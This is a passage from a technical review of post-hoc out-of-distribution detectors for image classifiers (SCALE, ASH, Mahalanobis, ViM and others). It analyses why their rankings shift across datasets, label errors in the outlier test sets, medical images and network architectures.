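| Score | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 68.56 | 75.89 | 38.40 | 89.47 |
| ReAct | 66.75 | 77.38 | 26.31 | 93.67 |
| ASH-S | 62.03 | 79.63 | 16.86 | 96.47 |
| SCALE | 59.76 | 81.36 | 16.53 | 96.53 |

Leaving out the pruning adds 1.73 points of AUROC on near-OOD images and 0.06 on far-OOD ones. Xu and colleagues give the far-OOD gain as 0.26 in their text, which does not match their table. ASH-S does better than SCALE on Textures, with a lower FPR95 (10.90% against 11.90%) and a higher AUROC, although they write that SCALE beats ASH-S on every dataset.

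### The mathematical case for rescaling

Xu and colleagues model an image's features as draws from a rectified Gaussian, the distribution used in the analysis of ReAct. They assume that γ = μ/σ, the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation before rectification, is higher for ID images than for OOD images. They argue that, for a suitable p, the top features then make up a smaller share of the total in ID images, which gives those images a larger r.

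The ratio can be written out. Let m be the p-th percentile of a standard normal distribution, with p now a fraction, and let

C = φ(m) / (1 − Φ(m)),

which is the average of a standard normal variable above that percentile. Measured in units of σ, the average feature is γΦ(γ) + φ(γ) and the average surviving feature is γ + C, so

r = (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)) / ((1 − p)(γ + C)).

With p = 0.85, the top 15% of features hold 35% of the total activation for an image with γ = 1, and the factor exp(r) is 16.9. For an image with γ = 0.5, they hold 44% and the factor is 9.6.

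Xu and colleagues' proof uses several approximations that it doesn't need. The derivative of r with respect to γ has the same sign as CΦ(γ) − φ(γ), which is positive whenever the percentile threshold is above zero. Under the model, a higher γ therefore gives a larger factor as long as pruning removes some positive activations.

They are less convincing on why detection gets worse when p is too high. In their tests, AUROC rose until p reached about 0.85 and then fell. They link this decline to a fall in C at high percentiles, but C as they define it keeps rising, from 1.55 at p = 0.85 to 2.06 at 0.95 and 2.67 at 0.99. They also suggest, more plausibly, that the ratio becomes unreliable because only about 100 of a ResNet-50's features are left to determine s₂ at p = 0.95.

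From the same model, they conclude that pruning harms detection. Pruning removes the share 1 − 1/r of an image's total activation, so images with a larger r lose more. If those are the ID images, their scores should fall more. But this assumes that the logits shrink in proportion to the activations, which depends on the weights. The assumption holds for rescaling, where all logits grow by the same factor, but it may not hold for pruning, because small activations may contribute mostly noise.

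The assumptions about the data are also questionable. To support the Gaussian model, Xu and colleagues report average p-values between 0.083 and 0.296 from a chi-square test, but a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not reject the model. The more important assumption is that γ is higher for ID images. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this false in three of OpenOOD's four standard tests. In those three, the top features held a larger share of the total in ID images for most values of p, so the model would predict that pruning helps and rescaling hurts.

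### Whether pruning does harm

Tests of pruning alone have given mixed results. Xu and colleagues report that AUROC on ImageNet fell steadily as they pruned more, whereas Djurisic and colleagues found a gain of nearly three points over energy with 60% of activations pruned. In Guglielmo and Masana's test with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ASH-P also beat energy, with an AUROC of 85.44% against 84.03%.

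Another approach is to compare ASH-S with SCALE, which differ only in whether they prune. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) retested both on several networks. The table shows its mean FPR95 values beside those from the other two groups. The groups used different OOD sets and in some cases differently trained networks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Classifier | Tested by | Energy | ASH-S | SCALE |
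|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Xu and colleagues | 58.41 | 22.80 | 20.05 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Hassan and colleagues | 57.48 | 22.83 | 21.89 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Guglielmo and Masana | 50.46 | 35.05 | 34.02 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | Guglielmo and Masana | 45.01 | 38.15 | 38.89 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | Xu and colleagues | 68.45 | 41.40 | 38.99 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | Hassan and colleagues | 58.92 | 35.84 | 38.31 |
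| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Guglielmo and Masana | 56.26 | 54.29 | 54.60 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | Xu and colleagues | 26.55 | 15.05 | 12.57 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | Hassan and colleagues | 22.41 | 11.71 | 19.88 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Guglielmo and Masana | 48.24 | 77.47 | 71.77 |

SCALE outperforms ASH on full ImageNet in all three tests, by one to three points, and Hassan and colleagues found the same on three other ImageNet networks. On the smaller datasets the results are mixed, and the largest gap, eight points on CIFAR-10, is in favour of pruning. "Pruning harms" is therefore a fair summary for the convolutional ImageNet classifiers in these tests, but not a general rule.

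Rescaling has a much larger effect than pruning and usually improves detection. In the last row, however, both rescaling methods do far worse than plain energy, while ASH-P, at 52.55%, is only about four points worse. Both rescaling methods also need non-negative features, because otherwise s₂ can exceed s₁ and the scaling factor is no longer meaningful.

The theory predicts these results poorly. SCALE beat both energy and ASH-P in three of Guglielmo and Masana's four tests, but its condition held in only one, so SCALE won at least two tests where the condition failed. This may be partly because they gave each method its best setting, and the shares can differ in the right direction at some values of p even when the condition fails.

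Other derivations also suggest that pruning can help. *VRA* (2023) used the calculus of variations to find the best way to change an activation. The solution suppresses abnormally low and high values and amplifies those in between. Mondal and colleagues' optimal function likewise set small values to zero for some OOD distributions. Both derivations treat each feature separately, so they don't cover a factor computed from the whole image, but they make it unlikely that small activations are always worth keeping.

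### What became of ASH's original explanation

Djurisic and colleagues explained ASH differently. They conjectured that large networks represent images in far more detail than the task needs, and that removing the excess makes known and unknown images easier to tell apart. They published an open call for better explanations along with the method.

A ResNet-50 can lose 90% of its features and only about one point of accuracy, so it clearly has more features than it needs for classification. But removing the excess doesn't seem to be what improves detection. If it were, ASH-P would provide most of the gain and SCALE, which removes nothing, would provide none, but the opposite happened on ImageNet.

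ASH-S remained a strong score on ImageNet after its explanation had failed. Hassan and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 22.83%, almost identical to the original 22.80%. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that the explanation for a method is correct. The explanation matters when someone wants to use the method on a new classifier. The idea of excess detail suggests that ASH should work on any large network, while Xu and colleagues' analysis limits it to cases where ID features are more evenly spread. Their explanation is more specific and easier to test, but it has now been called into question too. The evenness of an image's features often adds information that its logits lack, and this empirical finding has held up best.

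### Making the percentile depend on the image

SCALE uses the same p for every image. Regmi's AdaSCALE varies it, so that images that already look suspicious get a smaller factor. The estimate of how suspicious an image looks comes from a small disturbance:

1. Change a small share of the pixels slightly, choosing those that have the least influence on the predicted class.
2. Run the changed image through the network and add up how far its highest activations have moved. This sum tends to be larger for OOD images.
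3. Multiply the sum by a weight and add a correction, the total of the highest activations after the change. The correction tends to be larger for ID images, which keeps the first signal from dominating.
4. Compare the result with those of some ID images. The higher it ranks among them, the more features AdaSCALE counts as survivors when it computes r.

The choice of percentile can change the score considerably for the same features. For the peaked image in the first toy table, with features (4, 3, 1, 1, 1), keeping one feature gives r = 10/4 and a factor of 12.2. Keeping three gives r = 10/8 and a factor of 3.5.

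Regmi reports that, on a ResNet-50, AdaSCALE improves on SCALE's FPR95 by 12.95% for near-OOD images and 16.79% for far-OOD images. The comparison in the last step needs only ten ID images. AdaSCALE also needs a second forward pass through the network and a backward pass to choose the pixels, although choosing them at random worked about as well.

AdaSCALE did less well in a later comparison. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a detector based on dominant activations and their variance, reports an FPR95 of 39.12% for AdaSCALE on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, compared with 15.58% for its own method combined with DICE.

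### Catalyst

Hassan and colleagues look for the factor one step earlier in the network. In a ResNet-50, each feature is the average of a 7-by-7 grid of activations, called a channel. Averaging discards information. A two-by-two grid with values (4, 0, 0, 0) and one with (1, 1, 1, 1) both give a feature of 1, although their maxima are 4 and 1. Catalyst computes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of every channel, clips each value at a threshold c, and adds up the results:

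γ = Σᵢ min(fᵢ, c),

where fᵢ is the chosen statistic for channel i. (This γ is unrelated to the ratio μ/σ above.) It then multiplies an existing score by γ. The score can be energy or the energy after ReAct, and for a nearest-neighbour distance, where higher means more OOD-like, Catalyst divides by γ instead.

Clipping prevents a few extreme channels from making γ large, so γ is high when many channels are active. In the ReAct toy example with c = 1 and the mean as the statistic, γ is 2.3 for the OOD image and 2.7 for the ID image. Multiplying the plain scores of 7.3 and 2.8 by γ gives 16.8 and 7.6, so the OOD image still wrongly scores higher. Multiplying the clipped scores of 2.3 and 2.7 by γ gives 5.3 and 7.3, so the ID image scores higher, by a wider margin than with ReAct alone.

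The ImageNet results show the same pattern. On a ResNet-50 with Huang and Li's four OOD sets, Catalyst applied to energy had an FPR95 of 28.42%, much worse than SCALE's 21.89%. Combining it with ReAct lowered FPR95 to 17.02% and gave an AUROC of 96.18%, compared with SCALE's 95.32%. The headline 22.25% reduction in FPR95 is relative to SCALE and amounts to 4.87 percentage points.

Hassan and colleagues also prove that multiplying the original score by γ widens the gap between the average ID score and the average OOD score. They assume that γ averages at least 1 for both ID and OOD images, that its average is at least as large for ID images, and that it is uncorrelated with the original score. Multiplying every score by 10 would also widen the gap without changing the order of any two images, so any evidence of better detection has to come from Catalyst's test results.

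Those results only partly support the idea that the gains come from information lost in averaging. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the best version uses the channel mean, which is the ordinary feature. The standard deviation and the maximum do slightly worse, at 17.46% and 17.64%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the maximum is clearly better than the mean when both are combined with ReAct, with an FPR95 of 13.19% against 19.88%. Hassan and colleagues found only marginal gains over SCALE when they used CIFAR-100 images as near-OOD inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

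## How rankings change with the dataset

Confidence scores and distance scores respond to different properties of an input, so which works better depends on where the outliers lie relative to the known classes. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built two small datasets that show how much the rankings can change.

### Two datasets in the plane

Every data point is a pair of coordinates, and there are two ID classes. MSP comes from a linear classifier trained on the ID points. The distance score is the negative distance to the nearest training point. Both approaches classify the ID test points perfectly in both datasets, so accuracy can't be used to choose between the scores.

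The first dataset has three tight clusters along a diagonal, with the ID classes centred at (−10, −10) and (−2, −2) and the outliers at (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's boundary crosses the diagonal near (−6, −6), about halfway between the ID classes. A linear classifier is more confident about points farther from its boundary. A typical ID point is 5.7 units from the boundary and a typical outlier is 17.7, so every outlier gets a higher confidence than every ID point, and MSP has an AUROC of 0%. The distance score has an AUROC of 100% because the outliers are about 12 units from the nearest ID cluster, while ID test points are close to training points.

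In the second dataset, ten outliers lie around the origin, between the two ID classes. One class is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8) with a radius of 2.5. The other is a ring of nine points around (−5, −5), plus six strays around (−0.8, −0.8), right next to the outliers. MSP reaches 100% because the outliers are closer to the boundary than any ID point. The distance score drops to 32.5% because many ring points look more isolated than the outliers. A typical outlier is only 1.1 units from the centre of the strays. Neighbours on the two rings are 1.0 and 1.7 units apart, and because half of the ID points are used as test data, a test point on a ring is at least that far from the nearest training point, and often farther.

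How the distances are combined matters as much as whether they are used. When Tajwar and colleagues averaged the squared distances to each class's training points and took the smaller average, the few stray points had little influence and the AUROC rose to 100%. Averaging over both classes together gave 0%, because the outliers lie between them.

These datasets prove that neither kind of score is better in general. They say nothing about how often the order flips on real images.

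### Sixteen pairs of real datasets

Tajwar and colleagues trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN. For each classifier, they used the other two datasets as out-of-distribution data, along with datasets of faces and scenes and two more of objects. They excluded pairs that shared too many classes, such as CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have nine of ten classes in common, leaving 16 pairs.

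They compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on the same networks, first without any OOD images for tuning. In this first comparison, ODIN used a temperature of 1,000, and neither ODIN nor Mahalanobis perturbed the input images. They repeated everything with a tenth of the training data, and again with settings tuned on OOD images. The table shows the number of pairs, out of 16, on which one score had the higher AUROC.

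| Comparison | All data, untuned | A tenth, untuned | All data, tuned | A tenth, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

No score won everywhere without tuning, and even swapping the roles of two datasets can reverse the ranking. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, Mahalanobis beat ODIN, 89.7% to 85.6%. ODIN won 78.5% to 75.3% when the datasets were swapped.

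Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs with all the training data but on only three with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. The smallest estimated variance would be about 46% of its true value by the random-matrix formula used earlier for Mahalanobis distance, compared with 81% for the full 50,000 images.

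A score they designed without a covariance matrix supports this explanation. It averages the squared distances to 20 training images per class, and it beat Mahalanobis on ten pairs with the smaller training set but on only four with the full one. However, the smaller training set also produced much weaker classifiers. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79% to 37%, so the features had changed too.

The win counts also overstate the reversal. Averaged over the 16 pairs, Mahalanobis led ODIN by 89.9% to 88.5% with all the data, and the two were nearly tied with a tenth of it, at 77.6% and 77.8%. ODIN won most of its 13 pairs by modest margins, several of them below one point, but it lost heavily when SVHN was the OOD set, scoring 55.5% on the CIFAR-10 classifier against 89.7% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis also did poorly on some pairs. With scenes as the OOD set, it scored only 50.9% on the CIFAR-100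 classifier, against 68.4% for ODIN.

With all the data, tuning hardly changed how often Mahalanobis beat ODIN. Tajwar and colleagues report 11 wins, although their results for the individual pairs give 12, the same as without tuning. With a tenth of the data, tuning raised Mahalanobis's wins from three to six, still a minority. Individual results changed much more. ODIN's result on SVHN went from 55.5% to 93.5%, mostly because of a larger change to the pixels. These tuned figures are upper limits, because each test pair used the settings that worked best on it.

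### The same detectors on CIFAR and ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues ran many more detectors on OpenOOD's fixed test sets. The table gives AUROC for seven scores on their ResNets, with the best in each column in bold.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | **83.34** | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
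| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 82.50 | 90.86 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Nearest neighbours | **90.64** | 92.96 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 82.57 | 88.06 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| ViM | 88.68 | **93.48** | 78.68 | 91.26 | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 81.87 | 92.31 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 82.38 | **93.90** | **78.17** | **95.74** |

Four scores lead at least one column. ReAct beats MSP by 8.4 points on ImageNet far-OOD and by 1.4 points on near-OOD, but it is slightly behind on both CIFAR-10 groups. Its 0.3-point deficit on CIFAR-10 far-OOD is smaller than the variation between training runs. ASH changes rank the most, leading both ImageNet columns but coming last by about 12 points in both CIFAR-10 groups.

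CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons differ in network, image size and OOD sets, so a change in ranking between them could have several causes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a cleaner comparison because they share the architecture, training recipe and far-OOD sets. On far-OOD images, ASH trails MSP by 12.2 points on CIFAR-10 but leads it by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 (80.58% against 77.76%). On near-OOD images, ViM goes from 0.7 points ahead of MSP on CIFAR-10 to 5.3 points behind on CIFAR-100, although the near-OOD sets differ slightly between the two.

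The near and far columns for full ImageNet use the same classifier and ID images, so they differ only in the outliers. Nearest neighbours is 5.0 points better than MSP on far-OOD but 4.9 points worse on near-OOD, and ViM is 7.5 points better and 3.9 points worse. Near-OOD features lie close to those of the classes they resemble, so distance in feature space helps much less there.

Zhang and colleagues observe that near- and far-OOD results on ImageNet rise roughly together, which suggests that progress on one group helps with the other. Among the post-hoc detectors, this pattern depends largely on a few that do badly on both groups. For the 15 post-hoc detectors that score above 70% on near-OOD, the correlation between near- and far-OOD AUROC is about −0.1, so once a detector works reasonably well, its far-OOD result is almost no help in predicting its near-OOD result.

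They also blame the lack of a winner partly on inconsistent evaluation in the past. That may explain why authors designed detectors around different test sets, but not the reversals in the table, which come from one consistent evaluation.

More recent work in the same framework has not produced a clear winner either. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with 34 others on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset. The method retrains the classifier to put the other classes in a fixed order behind each predicted class, so it is not post-hoc. It treats departures from that order as a sign of an outlier. On average it came second on near-OOD and third on far-OOD.

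### Known objects in the outlier sets

Some differences between datasets come from mistakes in the test sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the usual OOD sets for ImageNet and looked for objects from its 1,000 classes, including objects in the background. They left out unclear cases. These are the shares of supposed outliers that contained a known object:

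| OOD set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| Textures without four overlapping categories | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

The shares for four other sets ranged from 26.9% to 53.4%. With 400 images, each figure has a margin of error of up to five points.

Some of the overlap comes from the category names, since Places includes hayfields and cornfields and ImageNet has classes for hay and corn. Other overlaps are accidental, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures. Of the four sets that Huang and Li assembled, the plant set has almost no overlap, unlike Places and Textures. Wang and colleagues also found many images in SUN that they could not distinguish from ID images.

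When an out-of-distribution test image contains an object from a known class, accepting the image counts as a false alarm even if the detector recognised that object. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A vision transformer recognises the oranges with high confidence, so MSP accepts the image, which counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classifies the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so the image is rejected, which counts as correct.

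Known objects in an outlier test set can reverse a ranking. Suppose 40 of 100 supposed outliers contain known objects. Detector A accepts 38 of these 40 and 10 of the 60 real outliers, so its measured FPR95 is 48%. Detector B accepts 20 of the 40 and 20 of the 60, so its measured FPR95 is 40%. B ranks higher even though it accepts twice as many real outliers.

Published results show signs of this effect. ReAct's FPR95 on Places was 33.85%, far below the share of Places images that contain known objects. Even if every image it accepted contained a known object, it must have rejected around 40% of the images that did. Part of its good result on Places therefore comes from rejecting images with known objects. However, a small familiar object in an unfamiliar scene is a borderline case, and some users might want the detector to reject it.

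The overlap also limits the AUROC that any detector can achieve. If OOD images with known objects score like ordinary ID images, a detector will rank them correctly against ID images only half the time. The best possible AUROC is then about 79% on SSB-hard and about 90% on average over OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets. Part of the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet may therefore come from the labels.

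When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the test images that contained known objects, a vision transformer's results improved more with Mahalanobis than with MSP. On Species, FPR fell by 25.6% for MSP and 33.2% for Mahalanobis. On Places, it fell by 19.6% and 26.3%. The label errors had made the difference between the two scores look smaller. This is stronger evidence that such errors distort the margins between scores than that they change which score ranks first.

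The NINCO dataset ("No ImageNet Class Objects") was checked by hand to keep out images that contain ImageNet classes. Its creators chose 64 classes that do not overlap with ImageNet and looked at every image, with a classifier's five best guesses on the screen to remind them of the known classes. They discarded anything ambiguous. They also deliberately chose difficult classes, so NINCO isn't a neutral sample of out-of-distribution images.

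Results vary greatly between classes even within NINCO. Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, the combination with the lowest mean FPR95, still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. On another pretrained vision transformer in the same tests, the maximum logit outperformed MSP mainly on the easier classes and roughly matched it on the hardest ones. A different mix of classes would therefore change the size of its lead.

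### Narrow test sets

A test set can favour one kind of score even when its labels are correct. Wang and colleagues warn that when a set has a central theme, a detector can easily do well by exploiting one peculiarity of the images. As a rough measure of this, they subtracted the average AUROC of nine detectors from the best AUROC on each set, using the same ResNet variant throughout. The gap was 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, 6.1 on iNaturalist, 10.5 on Textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O.

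On Textures, ViM's residual alone does far better than scores based on logits. When a paper averages results over four datasets, a gain this large on Textures can outweigh losses on the other three, as it did for nearest neighbours on the ordinary ResNet-50.

The largest gap has another cause, which is how the images in ImageNet-O were selected. The dataset covers many kinds of object, but it includes only images to which a ResNet-50 gave a confident wrong answer. This puts every score based on confidence at a disadvantage, so MSP's 57% on ImageNet-O is weak evidence of how it would do on outliers that weren't selected this way. The gap is a useful warning sign, but it also depends on which nine detectors are compared.

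Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O to avoid both kinds of bias. They began with 125,436 Flickr photographs from an existing collection that was gathered without a list of classes. Human labellers saw each photograph alongside the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked most likely, each with a similar example image, and judged whether the photograph belonged to any of them. At least two people labelled each photograph, and Wang and colleagues kept only the 17,632 that the labellers agreed were outliers.

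This procedure could have missed some known objects, because the labellers had no prompt to look for the right class if the classifier did not list it among its ten guesses. The remaining 4.9% is still small compared with most other sets. OpenImage-O also consists of photos people post on Flickr, which may not represent the outliers in images from a factory camera or a microscope.

### Blank images and other simple tests

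Natural photographs also leave out some inputs that should be easy to detect, such as the blank images that a broken or covered camera can produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests" with simple artificial images, using the same 10% limit that Müller and Hein later used, and reported the failures separately so that a good average would not hide them.

Scores that do well on photographs often fail on synthetic images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution, whereas MSP rejected them all. This fits Müller and Hein's account of short feature vectors.

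MSP can also fail. On the same ConvNeXt, it accepted 60.5% of the images in another unit test. A detector can pass the test on single-colour images in general but fail completely on black ones, so even closely related inputs need separate tests. A simple score that compares only the direction of a feature vector with the directions of the classes was more reliable, failing several tests on seven of the 26 networks.

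### Medical images

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from everyday photographs. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc detectors on medical images, using 14 datasets in three benchmarks:

- MIDOG uses small crops from microscope slides of tumours. The classifier distinguishes dividing cells, lookalikes and crops with neither. The near-OOD images come from other tumour types, some of them from dogs.
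- PhaKIR uses frames from gallbladder operations. The classifier identifies ten surgical instruments or reports that there is none. The near-OOD images show different instruments, mostly in other operations.
- OASIS-3 uses magnetic resonance scans of the brain. The classifier separates healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease. The near-OOD scans show strokes and tumours, or come from a different technology, computed tomography (CT).

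The table shows their near-OOD AUROC next to Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet near-OOD results. Multi-layer Mahalanobis combines distances from several layers of the network.

| Score | ImageNet | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Medical mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 49.67 | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 |
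| Nearest neighbours | 71.10 | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99 | 52.23 | 67.73 | 71.69 | 63.88 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 57.40 | 48.38 | 70.23 | 58.67 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 56.02 | 40.17 | 76.52 | 57.57 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 |
| DICE | 73.07 | 54.15 | 53.33 | 26.14 | 44.54 |

On the medical images, the ranking of these ten scores is close to the reverse of their ImageNet ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.59. ReAct and ASH lose their advantage, energy falls below chance on average, and plain Mahalanobis moves from near the bottom to near the top. Gutbrod and colleagues call ViM the closest thing to an all-round method. That description is fair for the medical images, but on ImageNet near-OOD ViM is four points worse than MSP.

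Gutbrod and colleagues acknowledge that the 96% for multi-layer Mahalanobis needs some caution. The method uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it is very good at detecting a different scanner or stain. On MIDOG, it separated images almost perfectly when the tumour type, species and scanner had all changed, but did much worse when only the tumour type had changed. It also uses examples of outliers to learn the layer weights, and the validation images came from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, so someone without such examples should not expect 96%.

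Confidence scores failed for a reason similar to the one in the first toy dataset. When the surgical classifier labelled a frame as "grasper", it gave that class an average probability of 79% on ID frames but 94% on frames from robotic kidney operations. The unfamiliar instruments had features close to those of the grasper class, which seems to have been a default for anything that did not clearly fit another class. On those frames, the scores based on the classifier's outputs had an average AUROC of 34%.

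The brain-scan classifier has only two classes, which removes most of the differences between such scores. MSP, GEN and a temperature-scaled softmax all had an AUROC of 53.50%, because with two classes they rank every image in the same order. Refinements designed to redistribute probability among a thousand classes therefore don't change the ranking here.

The expectation that far-OOD images are easier to detect also failed on PhaKIR, where 19 of the 24 detectors did worse on them than on near-OOD images. One of the two far-OOD sets shows polyps in the bowel, and the classifier confidently assigned many of these images to its "no instrument" class, which is arguably correct. They are outliers only if the class means "this operation, with no instrument in view" rather than simply "no instrument".

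It is unclear why feature-based scores do better on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues note that pixel values vary less in MIDOG and PhaKIR than in ImageNet (a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with 0.23) and that medical classifiers usually have few classes. Both properties might make feature clusters more compact, but Gutbrod and colleagues did not test this. Their networks also differ from the ImageNet ResNet-50, so the data may not be the only cause.

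Part of the reversal comes from disagreement about what a detector should flag. In their full-spectrum tests, Zhang and colleagues want a detector to accept known classes in an unfamiliar style. Gutbrod and colleagues want it to flag such images when the change could make the classifier unreliable, and they count CT scans of the same patients as near-OOD even though the diagnoses have not changed. A detector that rejects every image from a new scanner would do well under Gutbrod and colleagues' definition and badly in the full-spectrum tests. A hospital that has checked its classifier on only one scanner would want those warnings, but a hospital that has trained its classifier on several would get many false alarms.

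## How rankings change with the network architecture

Rankings can also reverse when the test images stay the same and only the network changes. Djurisic and colleagues, who introduced ASH, tested it on Huang and Li's four OOD sets using two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the more compact MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones. On ResNet-50, ASH-B did better than DICE combined with ReAct, with a mean FPR95 of 22.73% against 27.25%. On MobileNetV2, the combination did better, with 31.64% against 35.66% for ASH-B. ViM's lead over Mahalanobis also almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced BiT, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer (ViT).

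### One test on a ResNet and a transformer

OpenOOD's leaderboard covers a ViT-B/16 as well as the usual ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana list the leaderboard's detectors alongside their own runs on both networks. The table gives mean AUROC over OpenOOD's five ImageNet OOD sets, ordered by the ResNet-50 results.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 90.42 | 68.64 |
| ASH-B | 88.75 | 52.57 |
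| ReAct | 87.15 | 79.12 |
| GEN | 84.60 | 85.33 |
| ViM | 84.44 | 86.51 |
| Energy | 84.03 | 72.35 |
| DICE | 83.80 | 75.53 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.63 | 87.60 |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.55 | 84.13 |
| MSP | 81.55 | 81.03 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.72 | 87.18 |

The two best scores on the ResNet-50 are the two worst on the ViT, and Mahalanobis moves from last place to second. The rank correlation between the columns is −0.61, about as strong a reversal as the one between ImageNet and medical images. MSP changes by only half a point, but it rises from tenth place to sixth because energy and the four methods built on it fall below MSP. GEN is fourth on both networks.

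The ranking on near-OOD images also changes with the ViT. ViM and nearest neighbours, which trailed MSP on these images with the ResNet-50, beat it by 3.5 and 0.6 points with the ViT. Distance in feature space can therefore help detect near-OOD images, depending on how well the network's features separate them from the known classes.

### Eleven scores on many networks

Two networks aren't enough to show which scores are reliable in general. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven scores on NINCO with many convolutional networks and transformers, some trained only on ImageNet and others pretrained on larger datasets. Nine of the scores are described above, and the other two are based on the direction of an image's features. The cosine score is the cosine between those features and the ones that represent the closest class. The relative version applies a softmax to the cosines for all classes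 and takes the largest result.

Of the eleven scores, only relative Mahalanobis and the cosine scores improved on MSP on most networks, while energy, ReAct and nearest neighbours did not. Plain Mahalanobis did best of all on a pretrained ViT but often did worse than other scores on other networks. Relative Mahalanobis was the best score, or close to the best, on most of them.

On every network but one, the best detector still used the features explicitly. The exception was an EfficientNet, a type of compact convolutional network, whose training data included 300 million additional images labeled by another network.

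Pretraining made a large difference to these scores. With MSP, more accurate networks had roughly correspondingly lower mean FPR95. This relation disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues paired each network with its best detector. Networks trained only on ImageNet then all performed about equally well, and most of those pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K did better. A pretrained BiT with an accuracy of only 82%, combined with ViM, clearly beat every network trained only on ImageNet.

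Higher accuracy from other kinds of pretraining did not bring the same benefit. The EfficientNet mentioned above and four ViTs pretrained with CLIP were among the most accurate networks in the comparison, but they did surprisingly poorly at detection. Replacing a classifier with a more accurate one could therefore make detection worse.

Changing the network can also change which images a detector misses. Mahalanobis had a good mean FPR95 on both the pretrained ViT and a pretrained ConvNeXt. With the ConvNeXt, it rarely did better on the classes that were hard with the ViT, and it also missed some classes, such as long-tailed silverfish, that it detected well with the ViT.

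Results on simple synthetic images also varied with the network. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that ViM and the two Mahalanobis scores are reliable on black, white and grey images only with BiT, a pretrained EfficientNetV2 and ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K. This overstates ViM's reliability, since on one such ViT it accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones, while Mahalanobis rejected all of them.

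These results also show that "vision transformer" is too broad a category for choosing a detector. On the ViT-B that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined most closely, energy was clearly better than MSP on NINCO, and nearest neighbours were much worse. On the ViT-B/16 in the table above, the order is reversed, with an FPR95 on NINCO of 54.73% for nearest neighbours, 77.28% for MSP and 94.14% for energy. The first set of results averages over NINCO's classes and the second over its images, but this is unlikely to reverse such large gaps. Both networks are base-sized ViTs, so differences in their training probably explain the reversal.

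### Testing whether the differences in rank are real

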